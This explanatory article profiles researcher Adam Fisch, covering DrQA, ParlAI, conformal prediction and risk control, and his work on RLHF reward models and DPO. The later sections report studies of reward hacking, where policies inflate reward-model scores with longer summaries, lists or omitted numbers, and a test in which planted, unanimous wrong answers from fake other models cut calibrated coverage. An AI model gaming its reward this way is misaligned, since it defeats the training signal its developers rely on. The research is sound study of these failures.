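# Adam Fisch: his career and research, from Facebook AI Research and MIT to Google DeepMind

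## Who is Adam Fisch, and what did he work on at Facebook AI Research?

Adam Fisch is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Many of his papers study how often machine learning models make mistakes, how to keep that rate below a chosen limit, and how to measure a model's quality when people can check only a few of its answers. The bibliography site CSAuthors, on its page *Adam Fisch*, lists at least 38 publications from 2016 to 2025, almost all with co-authors. Most of the dates below come from a CV Fisch wrote shortly before finishing his doctorate.

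- 2011 to 2015: Princeton University, bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering, with a thesis on navigation for a robotic vehicle.
- August 2015 to August 2017: research engineer at Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in New York, after a summer internship at Facebook in 2014.
- September 2017 to 2023: PhD at MIT under Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola. MIT issued the thesis, *Conformal Methods for Efficient and Reliable Deep Learning* (2023), in September 2023.
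- June 2019 to February 2020: intern at Google AI Language in Seattle, working on image captions that answer questions real users have asked.
- June to October 2022: intern at DeepMind in London.
- From 2023 or early 2024: research scientist at Google DeepMind.

The last date is an estimate from paper affiliations. *Towards Robust and Efficient Continual Language Learning* (Fisch, Rannen-Triki and colleagues, July 2023) still listed his affiliation as MIT and described the work as an internship project. A footnote in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) states that he "is now at Google DeepMind"; that paper first appeared in June 2023 and was published at a conference in 2024. He was still at Google DeepMind in March 2026, according to the author list of *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

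On his homepage, Fisch says he works on efficient and reliable machine learning. He asks how to use existing models in open-ended settings, limit the damage from their errors, and make predictions more efficiently with models that have billions of parameters. He is particularly interested in rigorous estimates of uncertainty, because models in real use "inevitably make mistakes" and users need to prepare for them. He also wants to use these estimates to save computation, since a smaller, simpler model can sometimes handle easy inputs while keeping the loss in performance within a tight bound. The applications he names include question answering, fact verification, lung cancer risk and drug discovery. The homepage does not discuss AI governance or catastrophic risk.

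### Language models, training and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network that is trained to predict text and can then answer questions or follow instructions. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters slightly, many thousands of times, to bring the network's output on examples closer to the desired output. Given a prompt, the trained model assigns probabilities to possible responses and draws one of them.

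Developers usually pre-train a model on a huge body of general text, then fine-tune the resulting parameters on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. To compare models, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule.

During his London internship, Fisch and colleagues tested how much the starting point of fine-tuning matters. They fine-tuned T5, a pre-trained language model from Google, on one task and then on a second, and compared its progress with that of a copy trained only on the second. They tested 1,757 pairs drawn from 55 English-language tasks. In many pairs, training on the first task made no marked difference. But after training on STS-B, a dataset about how similar two sentences are, 73% of the models did more than 5% better on a combined measure of speed and accuracy in learning the next task. After training on a mathematics dataset,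 70% did more than 5% worse. The team had deliberately looked for extreme pairs, so these effects are rarer in general than the sample suggests. To choose a better starting point, they used a small decision-tree model that picks among saved versions, always including the original pre-trained model.

Large pre-trained language models came after Fisch's time at Facebook. The systems he worked on there were smaller networks trained for a narrower task, although they used word representations learned from large text collections.

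### Question answering at Facebook

According to his CV, Fisch implemented algorithms for large-scale representation learning and personalized ranking at FAIR, and researched neural methods for language and question answering. *StarSpace*, which appeared in 2018 after he had left, belongs with the work on representation and ranking. It is a general method for representing different kinds of things, such as words, documents and users, as points in one shared space, so that a program can rank or recommend them by distance.

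His first listed paper, *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (2016), belongs with the second. A key-value memory network stores facts as pairs of keys and values. It compares a question with the keys to find relevant entries, then uses their values to produce an answer. The paper also introduced WikiMovies, a collection of about 96,000 questions and answers about films, which the team used again a year later for a more ambitious system.

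That system was DrQA, which Chen, Fisch and colleagues built to answer factual questions using only the text of Wikipedia (*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, 2017). Danqi Chen, the first author, was a Stanford student who did most of the work while at FAIR. Earlier systems such as IBM's DeepQA combined encyclopedias, databases and news, so they could rely on the same fact appearing in several places. DrQA uses a single source, where the evidence may appear only once, so it has to find that evidence and read it correctly. It splits the job between a Document Retriever and a Document Reader.

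One of the team's example questions was "How many of Warsaw's inhabitants spoke Polish in 1933?" The retriever, which uses no machine learning, represents each article as a long list of numbers based on counts of its words and pairs of adjacent words. The pairs preserve a little word order. A standard weighting called TF-IDF raises a term's number when the article uses it often and lowers it when many other articles use it too, so "Warsaw" counts for far more than "many". Because there are too many distinct pairs to store separately, a hash function assigns each one to one of 2<sup>24</sup> (about 16.8 million) bins. The retriever converts the question the same way and returns the five best-matching articles out of 5,075,182.

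The Document Reader then works through the paragraphs of those five articles. For every word it starts from several pieces of information:

- a vector of 300 numbers that represents the word's general meaning;
- whether the word also occurs in the question;
- its part of speech, its frequency, and whether it names a person, place or similar entity;
- a softer comparison with the question's words, which lets "car" match "vehicle".

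A recurrent network, which processes a sequence word by word while carrying forward a summary of the words so far, passes over the paragraph in both directions. It produces a vector $\mathbf{p}_i$ for the word at position $i$ that reflects the surrounding text. Another recurrent network condenses the question into a single vector $\mathbf{q}$, giving more weight to the important words. Two learned matrices, $W_s$ and $W_e$, then score each word as a possible start or end of the answer:

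$$P_{\text{start}}(i) \propto \exp(\mathbf{p}_i W_s \mathbf{q}), \qquad P_{\text{end}}(i) \propto \exp(\mathbf{p}_i W_e \mathbf{q})$$

DrQA scores each span of text by multiplying the start score of its first word by the end score of its last word. It considers only spans whose end lies at most 15 words after the start, and returns the one with the highest product. To compare spans from different paragraphs, the team used raw exponentials for these scores instead of probabilities that sum to one within each paragraph. The product therefore ranks answers but doesn't give the probability that an answer is correct. Fisch later did his doctorate on guarantees about that probability.

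The Document Reader depended heavily on the comparison with the question's words, though either the exact match or the soft match was nearly enough on its own. When Chen and colleagues removed one of the two, the F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell only from 78.8 to 77.3. When they removed both, it fell to 59.4.

### What happened when DrQA had to search

The main test was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. People wrote its questions about Wikipedia paragraphs they were shown, and each answer is a span of the paragraph. Given the right paragraph, the Document Reader returned exactly the expected words for 70.0% of the questions in the test set, close to the best systems of February 2017. A conference poster by Chen and colleagues lists 70.7% for the Document Reader, 75.7% for the best system of July 2017, and 82.3% for humans.

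Those figures assume that someone has already found the paragraph. On SQuAD's development set, a separate batch of 10,570 questions, the Document Reader scored 69.5% with the right paragraph, 49.4% with only the right article, and 27.1% when DrQA had to search all of Wikipedia. (The full-search version left out some grammatical features, which had not helped in that setting.)

Retrieval explains only part of the fall. The answer text appeared somewhere in the five retrieved articles for 77.8% of the questions, compared with 62.7% for Wikipedia's own search engine. If missing articles were the only added difficulty, one would expect roughly 77.8% of 49.4%, or about 38%, but the actual figure is 11 points lower. This estimate is rough because an article can contain the right words without supporting the answer, but the gap suggests that the extra articles also supplied plausible wrong answers.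 The drop from paragraph to article supports this, since Chen and colleagues attribute many of those errors to sentences on nearly the same topic as the question.

They also blame the questions. People wrote them while looking at a paragraph, so the wording can be ambiguous without it. A question about "the treaty" is clear next to a paragraph on one treaty but nearly impossible to answer from five million articles. Some of the fall from 69.5% to 27.1% is therefore due to SQuAD rather than DrQA.

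The team broadened the training data with three collections: CuratedTREC, from a long-running series of question-answering competitions; WebQuestions, from Google search suggestions; and WikiMovies. These had questions and answers but no source paragraphs, so the team ran the retriever on each question, kept paragraphs that contained the known answer, and selected those whose wording near the answer overlapped most with the question. This technique, called distant supervision, produces training examples with little effort, but some of the paragraphs mention the answer only by coincidence.

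| Questions | Answer text in the five articles | Trained on SQuAD only | Then fine-tuned on each collection | Trained on all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.8% | 27.1% | 28.4% | 29.8% |
| CuratedTREC | 86.0% | 19.7% | 25.7% | 25.4% |
| WebQuestions | 74.4% | 11.8% | 19.5% | 20.7% |
| WikiMovies | 70.3% | 24.5% | 34.3% | 36.5% |

The last three columns give the share of questions that DrQA answered exactly right using the whole of Wikipedia. Joint training beat SQuAD-only training on all four collections, though the gain on SQuAD was under three points. Fine-tuning separately on each collection helped nearly as much, so Chen and colleagues credit most of the improvement to extra data of the right kind and little to skills carried over between collections. YodaQA, an open-source system that could also use databases, did better on the two collections where the systems could be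 compared, scoring 31.3% on CuratedTREC and 39.8% on WebQuestions.

Later systems kept DrQA's retrieve-then-read design but replaced its components. They often find passages by comparing learned vectors instead of word counts, and a language model writes the answer instead of copying out a span. This approach is now known as retrieval-augmented generation, and the field remains active. Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) lists a competition on it, and Google Research's *Google at ICLR 2026* (2026) includes a paper on the theoretical limits of retrieval by learned vectors.

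### ParlAI

DrQA also became one of the first models in ParlAI, an open-source toolkit for dialogue research. *ParlAI* (Miller, Feng and colleagues, 2017), which Fisch wrote with seven others, raised the concern that researchers were tailoring models to the quirks of single datasets. SQuAD models, for instance, answered questions by predicting the start and end of a span in the text, which doesn't work for a yes-or-no question when neither word appears there.

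They treated every task as a conversation. A "teacher" poses the problem and an "agent" replies, using a single message format with fields for text, reward and whether the episode has ended. Any agent could then attempt any task, or several at once, without new code. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, used the same format, so a researcher could put a person in a model's place to collect data or rate a model's replies. The first release, which Miller and colleagues presented in Copenhagen in September 2017, supported more than 20 tasks, including question answering, restaurant booking, small talk and conversation about images.

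DrQA was less accurate in ParlAI's more general setup, which supplied the text of the correct answer but not its position in the paragraph. Its score on SQuAD's development questions dropped from 69.5% to 66.4%. When Miller and colleagues trained it jointly on SQuAD and bAbI, a set of simple artificial reasoning puzzles, its SQuAD score fell further, to 63.4%. Joint training also cut accuracy from 98.1% to 54.3% on puzzles that require combining two facts, but raised it from 45.4% to 58.1% on three-fact puzzles. The team saw this as a challenge to find learning methods that benefit from training on many tasks at once.

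Language models later met part of that challenge outside ParlAI. By 2023, Fisch and colleagues were describing them as a flexible way to express varied tasks with the same kind of input and output, which is much of what ParlAI had tried to provide in software. ParlAI grew to include more than 40 public datasets, by Meta AI's count. The code has been read-only since its owner archived it on 3 November 2023, according to the notice on Facebook Research's *ParlAI General Discussions*.

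## What did his MIT research show about making model errors predictable?

Large models cost a lot to run and make mistakes that are hard to foresee. Fisch's doctoral thesis, *Conformal Methods for Efficient and Reliable Deep Learning*, addresses both problems. Fisch based its methods broadly on conformal prediction, which turns any model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Most of the experiments are on language, with others on images, drug discovery and medicine.

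His advisers, Barzilay and Jaakkola, co-wrote many of his papers from these years. Apart from them, his most frequent co-author was Tal Schuster, who co-wrote seven of the 17 papers in Fisch's CV. Schuster started in the same MIT laboratory and had moved to Google Research by early 2022, so the two later both worked at Google.

Two of Fisch's 2021 papers were separate from his conformal work. He wrote *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, about fine-tuning a language model on only a handful of examples, with Tianyu Gao and Danqi Chen, the first author of DrQA. With Schuster and his advisers, he created VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset that pairs a claim with nearly identical passages, only some of which support it.

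### Conformal prediction

DrQA's scores could rank answers but couldn't tell a user how likely the top one was to be right. Conformal prediction deals with this by returning several answers when the model is unsure. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. Fisch mostly used a cheaper variant, split conformal prediction, which has four steps:

1. Train a model as usual, but keep aside a calibration set of $n$ labelled examples.
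2. Give the correct answer to each calibration example a nonconformity score, which is high when the model rates that answer as unlikely. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for it.
3. Choose an error limit $\epsilon$. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\epsilon)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, score every possible answer and keep all those at or below the threshold.

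With 99 calibration examples and an error limit of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If there are eight examples or fewer, the position is beyond the end of the list, and the only safe option is to keep every answer.

The method works because of exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration and test examples could have come in any order with equal probability. Add the score of the new example's correct answer to the 99 others. If the examples are exchangeable, that score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In those cases the correct answer ends up in the set. In general, for a new input $X_{n+1}$ with correct answer $Y_{n+1}$ and prediction set $C(X_{n+1})$:

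$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model produces larger sets, and a set that lists every possible answer satisfies the guarantee trivially.

The guarantee is also an average over inputs and over possible calibration sets, so the 90% need not hold for each input or each kind of input. If one question in ten is hard, a method could include the right answer for 95% of the easy questions and only 45% of the hard ones, and still reach 90% overall. A doctor can't assume that the 90% applies to an unusual patient.

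### Making the sets small enough to use

When there are thousands of possible answers, prediction sets with a 90% guarantee can be too large to be useful. In *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020), Fisch, Schuster and colleagues addressed two causes of this problem.

The first was that standard conformal prediction is designed to include one particular labelled answer, even when others would do. Several Wikipedia articles can confirm that Michael Collins took part in the Apollo mission to the moon, and a user needs only one. With expanded admission, the team gave each calibration example the lowest score among all its acceptable answers. These scores can't be higher than the originals, so the threshold falls and the sets shrink. In exchange, the guarantee covers only the presence of at least one acceptable answer, and it depends on a reliable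 rule for deciding which answers are acceptable.

The second problem was the amount of computation, since a slow, accurate model has to score every candidate. The team put models in a cascade, in which a fast one discards obviously bad candidates before a slower one examines the rest. Because each extra model could discard the right answer, they kept the guarantee by applying a statistical correction for repeated testing. At each stage they assumed that a candidate would pass all the remaining tests, so early pruning never removes a candidate that the full series of corrected tests would have kept.

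The drug-screening experiment used ChEMBL, a database of molecules and their measured properties. Given a requirement such as "has property A but not property B", the system had to return a set with at least one suitable molecule. The models were tested on molecules and combinations of properties that were not in their training data. The model that needed less computation was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The other was a group of five neural networks that took the molecule's structure as input. The table gives the average number of candidates in a set when the target was 90%.

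| Task | Standard method | Expanded admission | Expanded admission with cascade | Scoring work left by the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug screening | 429.8 | 84.1 | 147.8 | 84% |
| Finding evidence for a claim | 13.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 73% |
| Answering questions from Wikipedia | 1,245.7 | 198.0 | 235.1 | 59% |

The last column compares the cascade with running all its models on all the candidates.

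Expanded admission cut the drug-screening sets by about four-fifths. The standard method's sets had been larger than necessary, containing a suitable molecule 99% of the time when the target was 90%. The cascade offered a worse tradeoff here. Judging by its 84% figure, about 68% of the molecules still went through the most computationally demanding networks, while the sets grew by three-quarters. In finding evidence, the cascade saved more computation and the sets stayed just as short. For question answering, even 198 candidates are far too many for a person to read, and Fisch and colleagues got the number down to about 11 only by lowering the target to 60%.

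### Conformal risk control

Standard conformal prediction treats all errors alike, because it considers only whether the right answer is in the set. Many applications need to measure how bad an error is. If a program marks a tumor on a scan, for example, missing 2% of it is much better than missing half. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to bound the expected value of a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. Fisch and Schuster were two of its five authors.

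Let $\lambda$ be a setting that makes the output more cautious as it rises, for instance by marking more of the scan as possible tumor. Let $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss on the $n$ calibration examples, $B$ the largest possible loss, and $\alpha$ the target. The rule picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The second term accounts for the new example's unknown loss by setting it to the largest possible value. If the examples are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new one is at most $\alpha$.

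Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the correct answer is missing and 0 otherwise. With 99 calibration examples and a 10% target, the rule becomes (number of errors + 1)/100 ≤ 0.1, which allows up to nine errors. At least 90 correct answers must fall within the threshold, so it is again the 90th smallest score.

The team tested the rule on images of polyps in the gut, with a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed. They calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on 781 others, across 1,000 random splits. The average share missed was 9.87%, so the rule was barely stricter than it needed to be. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have gone over 10%. The guarantee allows this because it covers only the average over calibration sets.

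The proof needs the loss to be monotone, meaning that it never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The share of missed pixels is monotone, since marking more of the image can't cause the program to miss more of the polyp, but the share of marked pixels that are wrong may go up or down. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that without monotonicity the rule can fail almost completely, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to $B$. They restored the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this makes the output needlessly cautious unless the original loss was nearly monotone. Two 2026 papers, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, develop theory for losses that aren't monotone.

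### Limiting the number of wrong answers

In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives*, Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2022) limited the wrong answers in the set, then tried to include as many right ones as possible. The usual guarantee is instead about how often the set includes a right answer. Their approach is meant for cases such as drug screening, where a laboratory has to pay for every molecule it tests and may need only one that works.

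Their method ranks the candidates by estimated probability and adds them to a set one at a time. A second neural network predicts how many members of each growing set are wrong. These predictions may be inaccurate, so the team used the calibration set to find a cutoff for them. To do this, they applied a form of the risk-control rule in which the loss is the number of wrong answers. The rule's condition holds because adding a candidate can never reduce that number. The method returns the largest set whose predicted number of wrong answers is below the cutoff.

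When allowed an average of no more than five wrong molecules, the sets included 36.1% of the suitable ones. Returning the same number of top-ranked molecules for every query found 29.8% and offered no guarantee. Sets designed to contain all the suitable molecules 90% of the time found 97.2% of them but included 63.6 wrong ones on average. When Fisch and colleagues allowed their own method that many wrong molecules, it found 97.0%. Their method's advantage is therefore that it lets users control the trade-off, and it gives better results when few wrong molecules are allowed.

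### Stopping early on easy words

Fisch and Schuster also used calibration to save computation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most current models are Transformers, which are built from a stack of layers, and normally every token goes through the whole stack. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) let the model stop partway and output a token once its confidence was high enough. Their most effective measure of confidence was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens.

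When the model stops early on a token, the layers it skips produce no results for later tokens to use. The team filled in the missing results by copying from the layer where the model had stopped, which did almost no harm. They tested this on news summaries with an eight-layer version of T5, using an ideal stopping rule that was given the full model's choice of token in advance. The model used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and the summary score fell from 38.32 to 38.24. Mistakes near the start of a text did more damage than later ones, so for the longer texts the team required more confidence at the beginning.

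The team still had to choose the confidence threshold. Quality doesn't always fall steadily as the threshold drops, so they couldn't use the monotone rule above. Instead they used Learn then Test, a framework that Angelopoulos and others had published in 2021. For each threshold, it assumes that the true loss of quality is above the limit, and accepts the threshold only if the calibration data make that assumption implausible. The team started with the strictest threshold, relaxed it in small steps, and stopped at the first one that failed. The guarantee is stronger in one respect than that of conformal risk control, because the expected loss of quality stays within the limit with 95% probability over the choice of calibration set.

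| Task | Layers used, loss limit 0.02 | Speed-up | Layers used, loss limit 0.05 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news | 3.75 of 8 | 1.96× | 1.73 of 8 | 3.53× |
| Translating English to French | 3.19 of 8 | 2.10× | 1.96 of 8 | 2.73× |
| Answering SQuAD questions | 1.65 of 8 | 1.63× | 1.65 of 8 | 1.63× |

The loss limits are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the layers are those that generate the output. The speed-up was smallest on SQuAD because its answers are only about five tokens long, so much of the time is spent reading the question and passage. The speed-ups also depend on hardware that can do many calculations in parallel. Checking confidence requires computing a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which roughly doubled the arithmetic per token in the fastest summarization run. Schuster and colleagues also tried a small classifier that needed far less arithmetic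 but usually gave smaller speed-ups.

Fisch later co-wrote *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* (2024), which describes how to save memory by running the same block of layers several times, with small adjustments on each pass, instead of storing separate parameters for every layer. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) combines this reuse of layers with the earlier idea by training the model to set how many passes each token needs.

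### Conformal prediction for generated text

Conformal prediction involves scoring every possible answer. That is feasible for a list of molecules, but nobody can list every possible summary of an article. Victor Quach, Fisch and colleagues solved this problem by calibrating the process that draws responses from a language model. Quach and Fisch contributed equally to the work.

The procedure draws one response at a time. It discards any response that is too similar to one already in the set or has too low a probability under the model, and adds the others. It then estimates the chance that the set contains an acceptable response, and stops once the estimate is high enough or it has drawn 20 responses. If every response had a known 30% chance of being acceptable, independently of the rest, seven draws would be enough for a 90% chance of at least one. In practice the chance is unknown and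 varies between prompts, so the team used Learn then Test to set the similarity, quality and stopping thresholds together. If no combination passes, the method returns no set, a form of abstention that Fisch later studied in its own right.

They tested it on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. An X-ray report counted as acceptable only if an automatic labeller gave it the same 14 labels as a radiologist's report. Averaged over 100 trials per task, the share of sets with no acceptable response never exceeded the chosen limit. On trivia questions, using the model's own probabilities to decide when to stop produced sets less than half as large as drawing a fixed number of responses did. For the longer texts, a fixed number of draws produced sets of similar size but wasted more draws.

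A reader given several X-ray reports still has to work out which one is right. The team therefore added a second calibrated step that picks out individual sentences likely to be correct, even in a report that is wrong elsewhere. Other researchers have since used the same principle to delete doubtful claims from finished answers. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, object that such cuts can leave a text incoherent or unhelpful, especially when later claims depend on earlier ones. They calibrate the sampling itself, so that whole responses with high confidence scores become more likely. On biographies and mathematics problems, this gave more useful answers than a filtering method, with the same guarantees. Their loss wasn't monotone, so they forced it to be, which made the method only slightly more conservative.

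Calibration cannot supply an answer that the model never produces, so the error rate cannot fall below the share of questions for which no sampled response is acceptable. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this minimum from the calibration set. If it is 15%, no rule for choosing the set of responses can keep the error rate to 10%. A developer then has to draw more responses, improve the model or accept more errors.

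### When new data differ from the calibration data

The most serious objection to all these methods is that their guarantees depend on the calibration data resembling the data the model is later used on. The conformal methods assume exchangeability, and the ones based on Learn then Test assume that all examples come independently from the same source. If a hospital calibrated a system on its own X-rays and then bought a new scanner or started treating a different group of patients, the proof behind the 90% figure would no longer apply.

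Angelopoulos and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee when the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Their method gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, and it works if those weights are right. For other changes, they proved a limit on how far the expected loss can rise. The limit grows with the statistical distance between the old data and the new. Neither result helps much if it isn't known how the data has changed.

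In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open-weight language models on multiple-choice questions so that their sets of possible answers would include the right one 90% of the time. They then tested the models with an invented conversation alongside each question, in which several other models seemed to give their answers. When those answers were all the same and all wrong, coverage (the share of sets that included the right answer) fell to 74%. It stayed above 90% when the other models' answers were mixed or correct.

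This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the test broke its central assumption. But the weighting method can't correct for the change, because the questions were the same kind as before and only the models' scores for the correct answers had changed. Without the answer key, a user would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Calibrating the models with the other answers in view could deal with this particular change, but the developer would have to anticipate it.

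## Why can training on human preferences go wrong, and what remedies has he worked on?

Conformal methods limit the errors of a model that has already been trained. At Google DeepMind, Fisch has also worked on errors in the signal used to train language models to give the responses people prefer. Four of his papers from 2023 to 2025 deal with such signals. Alekh Agarwal of Google Research co-wrote all four, and Jacob Eisenstein and Jonathan Berant of Google DeepMind co-wrote three.

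### How RLHF works and how it fails

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores how good a response is. Most reward models assume that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$:

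$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of 1 means that about 73% of people would choose the first response.

Developers then train the language model, called the policy in this setting, to earn high scores. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model before preference training:

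$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and a larger $\beta$ penalizes that movement more.

The reward model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like the ones in that set, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, the policy can raise its score by writing more without writing better, which is called reward hacking. The KL penalty limits reward hacking by keeping the policy close to where it started, but the penalty doesn't account for how accurate the reward model is on a given response.

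### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should make the combined score harder to exploit. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea. Eisenstein and Berant were among its four core contributors, and Fisch was one of the other eight authors.

The team pre-trained five copies of T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of training text. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), writing an assistant's next turn in a conversation (Helpfulness), and summarizing news articles without contradicting them.

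The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. The largest averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the team used them to pick the best of 16 responses, two models from different pre-training runs chose different responses more than half the time on both TL;DR and Helpfulness. The human comparisons had not determined how to score unfamiliar responses, and each model scored them differently.

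When a reward model picked a response because it had overrated it, other models from the same pre-training run tended to overrate it too, while models from other runs scored it much lower. An ensemble (a group of models whose scores are combined) therefore works better when its members have different pre-training. On the TL;DR summarization task, a single large reward model picked summaries that beat those of the original policy 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. Five models that differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and five that differed in pre-training reached 90%.

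The team tried several ways of combining scores, including the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. They performed similarly, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) later derived the mean, the minimum and a penalty for variance from a single formula. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves why averaging reduces reward hacking.

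Averaging did not eliminate it, though. After RLHF with the pre-training ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues still found five hacks:

- About half of the Helpfulness responses were lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data.
- TL;DR summaries doubled in length.
- The longest sequence that a TL;DR summary shared with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became much shorter.
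- News summaries also left out more of the numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors.

Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. In the TL;DR data, for instance, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and all the reward models kept giving longer summaries higher scores, even at lengths far beyond those in the data.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part $c$ that all the models share and a part $u$ that is its own. If the parts are independent, the average of $J$ models has an error variance of

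$$\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

If both variances are 1, a single model has an error variance of 2 and the average of five models has 1.2, but adding more models can never bring it below 1. Disagreement between the models depends only on $u$, so they can agree closely and all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab proved that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared part of the error. Finding it requires outside evidence, such as an answer key, or further assumptions.

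Using models from different developers may not be enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgment of four language models from different families, including the model being trained. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first, then fell with further training while the average reward kept rising.

### Why DPO can make good responses less likely

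Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It works offline, on a fixed set of responses, whereas RLHF works online, scoring new responses as the policy produces them.

DPO relies on a mathematical property of the RLHF objective. For a given reward, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. One can also run this calculation backwards, from a policy to the reward for which it would be the best. This implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. DPO fits the implicit reward to people's choices. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_\ell$, the loss is

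$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_\ell|x)}{\pi(y_\ell|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}\right)$$

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), Fisch, Zayats and colleagues analysed what happens when each pair has only one label, which is common in practice. Fisch was the first author and a core contributor, and Eisenstein and Berant were co-authors. With one label, the preferred response has won 100% of its comparisons. No finite gap in reward gives a probability of 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the ratio in the formula grows towards infinity.

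The DPO loss depends only on that ratio. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the two responses a probability of 1%, and $\beta$ is 1. The loss starts at 0.69. If training cuts the preferred response to 0.1% and the rejected one to 0.0001%, the ratio is 1,000 and the loss falls to 0.001, even though the preferred response is now ten times less likely and almost all of the probability the two responses started with has gone to other responses.

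Fisch and colleagues proved that a policy can reach DPO's optimum while giving almost no probability to any preferred response, if no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can adjust each response's probability separately. It only needs to give the rejected responses zero probability and the preferred ones more than zero. The rest can go to text that appears nowhere in the data. A larger $\beta$ slows the process but doesn't change the outcome. Real networks can't adjust every response separately, but they have billions of parameters and are usually trained with only one label per pair. Other researchers had already seen the probability of preferred responses fall during DPO training.

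The team also analysed a very simple policy that ignores word order. Training this policy shifts probability towards a response that repeats only the token whose count differs most between the preferred and rejected responses. The preferred response loses probability fastest when the two responses are nearly alike. Stopping training early is therefore a compromise, since the policy may go wrong on similar pairs before it has learned much from the others.

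### Distilling a reward model

Their remedy brings the reward model back but keeps the training offline. First they train a reward model on the comparisons. Then they train the policy so that the difference in its implicit reward between two responses matches the difference in the reward model's scores. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. The loss is

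$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}{\pi(y_2|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}\right)^2$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and the reward model scores the first one higher by 1. With $\beta=1$, the distillation loss is zero when the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is 1. The first response is then $e\approx 2.72$ times as likely as the second, so the policy settles at about 73% and 27%. DPO with a single label preferring the first response would keep pushing its probability towards 100%, whereas distillation has a finite target because the reward model's scores are finite.

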